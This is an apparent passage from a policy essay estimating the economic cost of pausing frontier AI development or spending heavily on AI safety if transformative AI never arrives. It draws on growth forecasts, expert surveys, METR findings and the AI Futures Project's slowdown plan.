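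AGI and transformative AI are also different. AI could transform the economy while remaining poor at a few professions, which would rule it out as AGI. Or AGI could exist and have only modest effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Erdil and Besiroglu that puts the odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Combining that with the panel's 80% gives a 60% chance of no explosive growth this century. The calculation is crude, since the definitions differ and a second industrial revolution might not need explosive growth, but it shows that the chance of no transformative AI could be well above 20%.

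The probability of a century without transformative AI could also be well below what the panel's answers suggest. Panellists who doubted that AGI would arrive may have been thinking of a ban, a war or a catastrophe that stopped its development. Transformative AI might have been attainable in such a future under a different policy, so that future wouldn't count as the no-transformative-AI scenario.

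The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which electricity is Level 8, agriculture Level 9 and the rise of humans Level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. If the Industrial Revolution belongs at about Level 9, their forecasts for Levels 9 and 10 add up to roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2040. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

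Other surveys show how much the wording matters. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. Taken together, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions. It collected the answers in December 2024 from about 10% of those it invited, and thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Both questions also set a higher bar than transformative AI, which needn't do everything.

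Few researchers seem to think human-level AI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Only 3.9%, about four people, thought AGI was unachievable, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the two results are compatible, since someone can believe that AGI is possible and still allow that the breakthrough might not come for a very long time.

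Near-term forecasts have swung back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By November 2026 the group had shifted back toward earlier dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its latest update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. These revisions are a reason to distrust any particular year, but they provide little evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2100.

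### The dispute over diffusion and speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps in the spread of a technology. Researchers invent new methods, companies build products from them, people and firms adopt the products, and the technology diffuses as organisations, laws and habits adjust. Fast progress in inventing methods needn't speed up diffusion.

Concern for safety slows the diffusion of AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed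 antibiotics, which made the tool look accurate in testing but didn't help doctors detect cases they hadn't yet recognized.

People need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which AI developers may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm.

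Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need to learn from the real world also slows AI development. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed. New medical or social knowledge may require experiments on people, which societies are unlikely to let AI companies scale up rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research has its own limits, since a large volume of papers can make it harder for new ideas to displace established ones.

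The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, but the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and most had begun without waiting for their institutions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count users rather than hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the 40% figure for the same reason. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

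The AI Futures Project's main argument concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are expert users of their own products, so the obstacles that slow AI adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them. If AI greatly speeds up their research, the resulting systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere. The project acknowledges that there are more barriers in industry, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but doesn't expect them to be insurmountable.

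It also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took two decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and future AI may not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth will be continuous, but adds that continuous growth can be very fast.

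The two sides therefore disagree most about how far rapid progress inside AI companies would spread to the rest of the economy. The length of the scenario favours the AI Futures Project, because even if its forecast for the next decade is badly wrong, a self-improvement loop that began in 2070 could still make AI transformative before 2100.

### What happened in 2026

AI capabilities rose quickly in 2026, at least on tests. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to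 AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to benchmarks still has force. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. Naam applies a similar argument to AI research in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the chart predicted.

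Anthropic's figures make a century without transformative AI seem less plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the company's reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Writing code is only part of research, though, and a company's reports about itself call for caution. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

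METR itself later examined Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

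This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, which was the AI Futures Project's central prediction. Outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on unreleased models. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

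AI was still mostly assisting human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

*METR introduces a new metric*, published in The Decoder, describes an experiment that illustrates the remaining gap between AI models and human researchers. METR entered six AI models in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. For human contributors, each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500, including the value of their time. The two best AI models achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and none remained cheaper than people once the budget passed roughly $3,300. Contestants had already cut training time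 from 45 minutes to under two, so easy improvements were scarce.

Outside AI companies, the evidence was closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had described. Thompson noted in May that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. Research reviewed by Karger and colleagues found a decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but no strong link between it and firms' adoption of generative AI.

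Average economic growth in 2026 doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would have expected it. Narayanan and Kapoor think large effects take decades, and the AI Futures Project expects them to follow an intelligence explosion that hasn't happened yet. A loss from another cause could also offset a gain from AI, since growth figures include only the net result.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 26% of Americans who used AI at work said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Among Anthropic staff, 59% said so. More than half of the staff also thought that AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about theirs. The staff may be seeing early what everyone will see later, or AI may suit their work unusually well. If the second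 explanation is right, progress at AI companies is a poor guide to the wider economy.

Economists expect limited effects even from rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked them to imagine a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and they forecast growth of 3.5% a year, a rate with precedents after the Second World War. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the 69 economists surveyed gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The study's expert groups disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

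These forecasts are the main reason to keep considering a scenario without transformative AI. Economists may be relying too heavily on past technologies, none of which could do research. But their view doesn't require technical progress to stop, so rising AI test scores are only weak evidence against it.

### Once the scenario is on the list

Savage was willing to ignore states that common sense dismisses as nearly incredible, but a century without transformative AI isn't one of them. Once a planner includes that future, the minimax regret choice doesn't depend on its probability. In the earlier two-future matrix, a regret of 300 would rule out heavy preparation even if the chance of no transformative AI were one in a million.

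Minimax regret ignores how likely each of the three versions is, even when they are listed separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that heavy preparation has a regret of 10 if AI stalls, 15 if the economy absorbs it slowly, and 40 if growth stagnates and ordinary AI is one of the few things still raising living standards. Only the 40 would matter, even if stagnation were the least likely of the three.

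Evidence can still affect the result by changing the size of the losses. The progress of 2026 made a century without transformative AI less likely, but it also made ordinary AI more useful, so a pause would give up more in such a century. An expected-value planner would weigh these two effects against each other. Minimax regret counts only the larger loss, so if nothing else in the table changed, faster progress would strengthen the case against a pause, even though the scenario behind that case had become less likely.

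## What would a pause cost if AI stayed an ordinary technology?

If transformative AI never arrives this century, a pause on training more capable models costs the world whatever growth those models would have added. A pause of about five years would probably cost between a few percent of one year's output and a full year's output, depending mainly on whether the economy catches up afterwards. A permanent pause could cost several times as much. In every case the loss is smaller than the total value of ordinary AI, because people would keep the models that already exist.

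### How the loss adds up

Let

- a be the number of percentage points that ordinary AI would add to economic growth each year,
- s be the share of that growth that needs models newer than the ones already built, and
- T be the length of the pause in years.

When the pause ends, output is a × s × T percent lower than it would have been. Suppose that ordinary AI would add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth (a), that half of this gain needs newer models (s), and that the pause lasts five years (T). Output is then 1.25% lower at the end of the pause. The gap grows steadily, so it averages half that during the pause, and the total loss over the five years is about 3% of one year's output.

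The rest of the loss comes after the pause. If the economy takes R years to close the gap at a steady pace, the whole loss is

asT(T + R)/2.

If the gap instead stays open for another H years, the whole loss is

asT(T/2 + H).

The share s depends on how fast AI would have improved. If progress has stalled, newer models would be little better than existing ones, so s is close to zero and a pause costs almost nothing. It might even save money, because companies would stop paying for training runs that bring little improvement and could use the chips to serve customers.

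The value of s is larger if AI would have improved steadily without the pause. It also grows with time, since a two-year-old model can probably do most of what a new one can, but a forty-year-old model probably can't. Treating s as constant therefore understates the cost of long pauses.

### How much growth ordinary AI might add

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity in 2024, and Cunningham (2025) explains the calculation in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Acemoglu assumed that AI was relevant to about 20% of tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving in labour costs on an automated task at 27%. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so the total productivity gain was 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu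 thought even this might be too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%.

The result depends heavily on the formula's inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. They also used historical comparisons, estimating that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s, and about 0.8 if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

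Cunningham's compilation covers 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Seven stay below one point throughout their range, and two have ranges that extend from below one point to above it. Three lie between 1.5 and 2.8 points. The remaining two, at 18 and 30 points, are excluded from this calculation because they come from models in which machines take over most or all human work, which would make AI transformative.

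The low forecasts are weaker evidence than they look because they aren't independent. Studies of Europe from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adapt Acemoglu's framework. The IMF study also reuses his figure of 23%, as does the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The middle forecasts aren't all independent either. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity gain of 1.5 points a year from two other forecasts on the list and worked out the consequences.

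Most of the estimates are also for rich economies. In the International Monetary Fund study, projected gains are larger in richer European countries, which have more of the office work that AI can help with. A figure for the United States may therefore overstate the global gain, at least in the early decades.

Penn Wharton's forecast is useful because it runs to 2075. In it, AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. The forecast leaves out new products and quality improvements, which is a large omission because much of the value of earlier technologies came from products that hadn't existed before.

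Surveys can estimate AI's effect on growth without relying on a single model. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public how fast the US economy would grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points is roughly how much growth these people expect AI to add, although some may have been optimistic for other reasons.

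The survey also helps estimate the value of better models. In its slow-progress scenario for 2030, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In its moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts as a whole expect economic growth of about 4% a year, which is 1.5 points above their overall forecast. AI that capable is at or beyond the edge of what counts as ordinary, so the 1.5 points are best read as an upper limit on the annual growth a pause could forfeit if AI stayed an ordinary technology.

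*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them in production and research, and companies can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Sytsma built a growth model in which new ideas come from researchers and ran it thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions (Monte Carlo runs). Tool World grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than it would have without AI. Agent World grew 3.8 points faster than Tool World on average, with a median of 2.6.

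For a world of ordinary AI, the relevant estimate of the cost of holding AI back is Tool World's 0.2 points, and part of that comes from models that already exist. Agent World's 3.8 points don't apply, because Agent World is a version of the benign scenario, with artificial general intelligence that is safe and works as intended. Its average is also sensitive to a few extreme runs. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make Agent World about twice as large as Tool World after 20 years, but in Sytsma's averages it is at least three times as large, because in some runs it ended up larger by several orders of magnitude.

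The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It largely limits its economic analysis to narrow or specialised AI, on the grounds that AI able to perform every human task would lead to explosive growth and a very different world.

### Which gains need newer models?

Acemoglu's estimate and others that use the same method mostly describe the spread of existing technology. They are based on a study of which tasks GPT-4, released in 2023, could perform with additional software. A halt to frontier training in 2026 wouldn't stop firms from using AI for those tasks, so most of the estimated gains would still occur. The estimates don't include the value of newer models, so they can't show that those models are worth little.

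Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption seems to reduce the loss from a pause, at least at first. If firms take decades to reorganise around a technology, most of them would spend a five-year pause still learning to use the models that existed when it began. The loss would come later, when they had got all they could from those models and the next generation was five years late. But better models may be easier to adopt, so a pause could also slow adoption. A hospital that can't use an assistant with a serious mistake in one case in fifty might be able to use one with a serious mistake in one case in five thousand.

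In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that even if AI progress stopped completely, the following 20 years would bring a revolution comparable to the internet. He argues that people have barely begun to explore what current models can do or to build software and businesses around them. A Semafor columnist agrees that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, provided that companies build enough data centres.

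This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much a pause would cost. Kokotajlo offers it as a guess, and he favours a slowdown for other reasons. More importantly, even if existing models would bring a large gain, newer ones could bring an equally large one. If each would add half a point to growth, then s is one half.

The harm from freezing a technology depends on when the freeze happens. Suppose governments had frozen the design of generators and motors in 1885 but let people install as many of the existing machines as they liked. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until decades later, so the harm would have seemed small for a long time. But Edison's early power stations used low-voltage direct current, which could serve customers only within about a mile. Without the later development of alternating current, it would have been hard to supply most factories and farms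 with electricity. A freeze in 1925 would have done much less harm, because manufacturers were already selling the kind of equipment that drove that decade's productivity gains.

A pause on AI would therefore cost the economy little if today's models resemble the machines of 1925, and a lot if they resemble those of 1885. Test scores improved rapidly during 2026, which suggests that better designs were still to come and so supports the 1885 comparison. The scores are weaker evidence about the economy, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give about the difference between tests and real work.

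### The cost of a five-year pause

The survey's median forecast for annual growth is 0.5 percentage points above the medium-run baseline. This calculation assumes that existing models would supply half of that extra growth and newer models the other half, or 0.25 points a year. A five-year pause begins in late 2026, and the calculation runs to the end of 2100, a little over 74 years. It ignores discounting and holds world output constant, so a 1% loss is the same amount in any year.

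If the economy catches up within five years of the pause ending, the total loss is about 6% of one year's output. If the 1.25% gap lasts until 2100, the loss is about 90% of a year's output. If the pause never ends, the gap keeps widening and the loss reaches about 690% of a year's output. The table also includes a low case of 0.05 points, which is a quarter of Sytsma's figure for Tool World, and a high case of 0.65 points, which is half of Aghion and Bunel's estimate for an AI boom on the scale of electrification.

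| Growth added by newer models (points a year) | Economy catches up in five years | Gap lasts to 2100 | Pause never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 18% | 140% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 90% | 690% |
| 0.65 | 16% | 230% | 1,800% |

In this table, the cost of a pause depends slightly more on whether the gap closes afterwards than on how useful newer models would have been. Within each row, a lasting gap costs about 14 times as much as one that closes, while the growth figure varies by a factor of 13 between the lowest row and the highest. The terms of a pause can also influence whether the gap closes, but not the growth figure.

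AI progress would probably catch up at least partly after a pause on large training runs, because academics would keep publishing ideas and chipmakers would keep improving their chips during the pause. Kokotajlo warns that computing power would accumulate during a slowdown, so developers could race ahead faster than before if the agreement broke down. That could be disastrous if AI is dangerous, but if it is only an ordinary technology, the same acceleration would help the economy recover the lost ground.

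Catching up is less likely if researchers leave the field, investors lose interest, or the rules stay in force after the pause and keep slowing progress. It is also less likely if growth from AI would have continued at a steady rate for the whole century, because a world that starts five years late would then stay five years behind unless it grew faster than it otherwise would have.

If the gains taper off, as Penn Wharton expects, a late start does less damage. Suppose a pause delayed all the gains in the forecast by five years, including those from existing models, and output levelled off after 2075 at 3.7% above what it would have been without AI. The delayed world would eventually reach the same level, but it would lose five years of the 3.7% gain, a total of 18.5% of one year's output.

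The same forecast suggests that 690% may be too high for a pause that never ends. That figure comes from adding 0.25 points a year until 2100, by which time newer models would raise output by more than 18%, about five times what Penn Wharton expects from all AI by 2075. Drawing straight lines between Penn Wharton's figures and holding the gain at 3.7% after 2075 gives a total of roughly 210% of a year's output by 2100. The world would lose that much if it gave up generative AI completely, and only part of it if it halted frontier training. However, Penn Wharton leaves out new products, which over 74 years could easily be worth more than everything it includes.

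In the illustrative matrix used earlier, heavy preparation stopped being the minimax regret choice at a regret price of 285% of a year's output. If newer models add 0.25 points a year, a five-year pause loses much less than that, even if the gap lasts to 2100. For the loss to reach 285% with a gap that long, either newer models would have to add about 0.8 points a year or the pause would have to last about 17 years. If the economy instead catches up in as many years as the pause lasted, the pause would have to last about 34 years at 0.25 points a year.

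The lower threshold of 150% may be more appropriate, because a pause delays the benefits of ordinary AI even in the dangerous scenario. A five-year pause with a lasting gap reaches 150% if newer models would add a little over 0.4 points a year, which is high but within the range of the forecasts. Both thresholds come from invented figures for the harm, so they are only useful for identifying which kinds of pause need a closer look. By this test, a pause looks safe if it has an end date and a chance to recover, but not if nobody knows how to end it.

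Very short pauses cost almost nothing if developers catch up. If every company stopped frontier training for two weeks and caught up over the next two, the loss would be less than a thousandth of a percent of a year's output, assuming AI adds 0.25 percentage points a year to growth. If only one company stopped, the loss would be smaller, because its customers could turn to rivals. But if the pause somehow left the whole world two weeks behind until 2100, the loss would add up to about 0.7% of a year's output.

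### What Plan A would stop

The most detailed recent proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo said in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* in August 2026 that he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes, while his co-author Thomas Larsen's median estimate is 2030.

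The plan would leave much of the AI industry running, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as a prescription to "slow everything down". Governments would ban rapid self-improvement by AI systems that automate their own research. Companies could keep training better models in monitored data centres, under a limit on capabilities that the two governments would raise together. The halt at the level of top human experts would come only in the mid-2030s. Throughout, companies could build data centres, sell access to their models and run as many copies as the economy could use, at least until growth became so fast that governments chose to restrain it.

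If AI stays ordinary because it stalls near its present level, models never reach the level of top experts, so a ban on exceeding that level never takes effect and costs nothing. The expense would come from everything the governments set up in the meantime.

Verification is a small part of that expense. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. It estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The initial hardware would cost less than 0.01% of one year's world output. If companies spent a trillion dollars a year on new data centres, the surcharge would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even over several decades, these costs would hardly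 affect the regret price.

Other parts of the plan could do more harm in a world of ordinary AI. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Good ideas would spread faster, but companies would have less incentive to look for them, because rivals could read about a better training method the same day. The ban on automated research might also block modest improvements. METR found that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. That speedup could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion or a one-off gain, and regulators would have to decide which it was before the evidence was clear.

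The provision for destroying data centres carries the largest risk. To make progress reversible, the plan would let the United States and China destroy the computing power built since the agreement if the other side broke it. Kokotajlo suggests remote switches that the rival controls, or building new data centres in third countries where either side could seize them. He accepts that the economic cost would be huge, but sees this as an advantage because nobody would use the option lightly. If AI is an ordinary technology, any use of the option would be a response to a false alarm or a political quarrel, and would destroy accumulated chips that might otherwise have helped the economy catch up.

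The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed the reverse arrangement, in which governments restrict new data centres but let software improve. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, since developers couldn't suddenly use years of accumulated chips if the deal collapsed. But if AI stayed an ordinary technology, Davidson's version could easily cost more than Kokotajlo's, because people need data centres to use existing models and a shortage would slow adoption in every industry.

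Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought the plan neglected this kind of world. One would have felt better about it if the AI Futures Project had spent more time on what to do if self-improvement stalls or slows. Another objected that delaying useful inventions would make the world worse for no reason, while problems such as falling birth rates continued. A third argued that if governments had held back AI a decade earlier, biologists would not have AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Someone replied that AlphaFold is a narrow system and that worries about superintelligence needn't slow such work. The third reader answered that AlphaFold uses the same kind of neural networks, so a crude halt could have stopped it too.

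The size of the loss would depend partly on the form of the restriction. One reader asked whether the plan puts a ceiling on capabilities, slows their growth by some proportion, or imposes a fixed drag. The reader wrote that someone who expects AI to have large but not revolutionary effects could accept a ceiling, because AI would never reach it. But a drag would cause losses every year, whatever AI turned out to be. Plan A combines a ceiling for the mid-2030s with a moving limit before then, which could act as a drag if officials were slow to raise it. Another reader doubted that whoever controlled the limit would resist using it to create artificial scarcity for profit.

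The same sceptic offered to support international restrictions if AI pushed annual growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or if it posed a proven security threat far beyond anything seen so far. Ordinary AI would never meet these conditions, so waiting for them would bring the regret cost close to zero. But if the danger is real, the restrictions might come too late. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, in which case growth and employment could look normal until shortly before an intelligence explosion.

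Defenders of the plan thought the loss would be small anyway. One described it as a few more years of living with problems that society already accepts, and judged this much less serious than a higher risk of extinction. The calculation roughly supports this view for a pause of a few years but is less reassuring about longer ones, and Plan A lets the halt continue indefinitely if researchers can't work out how to make AI safe. This could matter if models reached the level of top experts but the economy absorbed them so slowly that AI never became transformative. The ceiling would then hold back an ordinary technology, possibly for decades.

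However, a pause would have a lower expected cost in a world without transformative AI if the agreement behind it was likely to break down. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the plan needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and steady progress in chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment small enough to hide.

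Kokotajlo has since come to doubt that everything should wait for a deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation might come first and make a deal easier to reach. He also welcomed a petition by 1,000 employees of AI companies asking for governments to be able to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. If AI is ordinary, the world would probably lose less from a pause in the United States alone than from a joint one, because users could switch to models from other countries. The difference might be limited, since Kokotajlo also believes that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress and would slow down too.

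### How much of a crash would a pause cause?

The growth calculation leaves out the financial system. Investors have bet heavily on AI continuing to improve, and a pause could cause share prices to fall, companies to cancel data centres and lenders to lose money. An analysis in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* uses a standard investment model to estimate what would make the firms' investment rational. It would take a productivity boom of about 170% in the AI sector, and output would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. Windfall Trust considers 5 points the most useful benchmark for decisions, but says even this depends on strong assumptions.

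If AI stays ordinary, many of these investors are heading for disappointment even without a pause. A gain of 5 points by 2030 is more than three times what Penn Wharton expects by 2035. So a crash that follows a pause isn't necessarily a cost of the pause, since the market might have crashed a few years later anyway.

Suppose a pause sets off a crash that costs 2% of one year's output. If there would have been no crash without the pause, because AI companies would gradually have earned enough to justify their share prices, the whole 2% belongs in the regret price. If an equally severe crash would have come three years later, the pause only brought it forward and adds nothing to the undiscounted total. If investors would have borrowed more during those three years, making the later crash cost 3%, the pause saved 1% of a year's output. These figures are invented, but the last case is plausible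 because a bubble that grows for longer usually leaves more debt behind.

The available evidence suggests that a crash would be painful but limited. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, the economist Josh Bivens expects that an AI boom unwinding within a year would drag heavily on growth. He thinks it probably wouldn't cause a recession if the economy were otherwise healthy, but cautions that it might not be. He also finds that technology shares had outperformed the rest of the market by less than they did before the crash of 2000, and that headlines exaggerate AI investment by quoting plans that cover several years. His investment figures end in mid-2025, so they miss the later growth in spending.

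The largest companies have substantial financial resources. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports that analysts expect Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to generate $5.5 trillion in cash from their operations over five years. Much of that would come from businesses that don't depend on frontier models, such as advertising and cloud storage. But the five are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Amazon alone raised a record $37 billion. Debt makes a sudden stop more dangerous because losses spread beyond shareholders, who chose to take the risk, to lenders and the people who depend on them.

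The design of a pause affects this risk too. A rule that halts new training runs but leaves companies free to serve customers would preserve much of the demand for chips and electricity. One of Kokotajlo's milder proposals would require companies to devote 80% of their computing power to customers and 20% to research. If AI is an ordinary technology, such a rule could make existing models cheaper to use. A ban on new data centres would directly harm builders, chipmakers and power companies, and would be more likely to cause a crash.

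If a pause were entirely responsible for a crash that cost 2% of a year's output, the crash would add about a third to the loss from a five-year pause followed by a full recovery, but very little to the loss from a gap that lasted until 2100. The greater danger is that a crash could bankrupt the companies and scatter the researchers that the economy would need to catch up, turning a temporary gap into a lasting one.

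## What would be lost by spending heavily on safety if the danger never came?

If transformative AI never arrives, the loss from safety spending is whatever the same money and people would otherwise have produced. A budget of 1% of world output for ten years would waste at most about 10% of one year's output. The loss would probably be smaller, because some of the money would pay for things useful anyway, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Some economic modelling supports budgets eight or sixteen times as large, and those could cost as much as a long pause.

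### What the world spends now

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety, but charitable giving is fairly well documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the online grant platform Manifund, lists the main funders. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough, since some funders give through others and several entries are guesses. For example, it lists an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

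More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security, and efforts to bring people into the field. Manifund puts the 2025 figure at $409 million because it combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

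Funders have also committed more than they have spent so far. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

Much less is known about what AI companies spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one company's estimate for a single week. The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research and development computing power, so it leaves out salaries and the computing power used to serve customers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of staff instead and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

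World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the charitable total for 2026 is about 0.0015% of that. Spending 1% would mean $1.2 trillion a year, around 650 times as much. Even if companies and governments together spend ten times as much as charities, which is only an assumption, the total would be less than 0.02% of world output. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year.

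### Jones's case for spending far more

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most developed argument for budgets of this size. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

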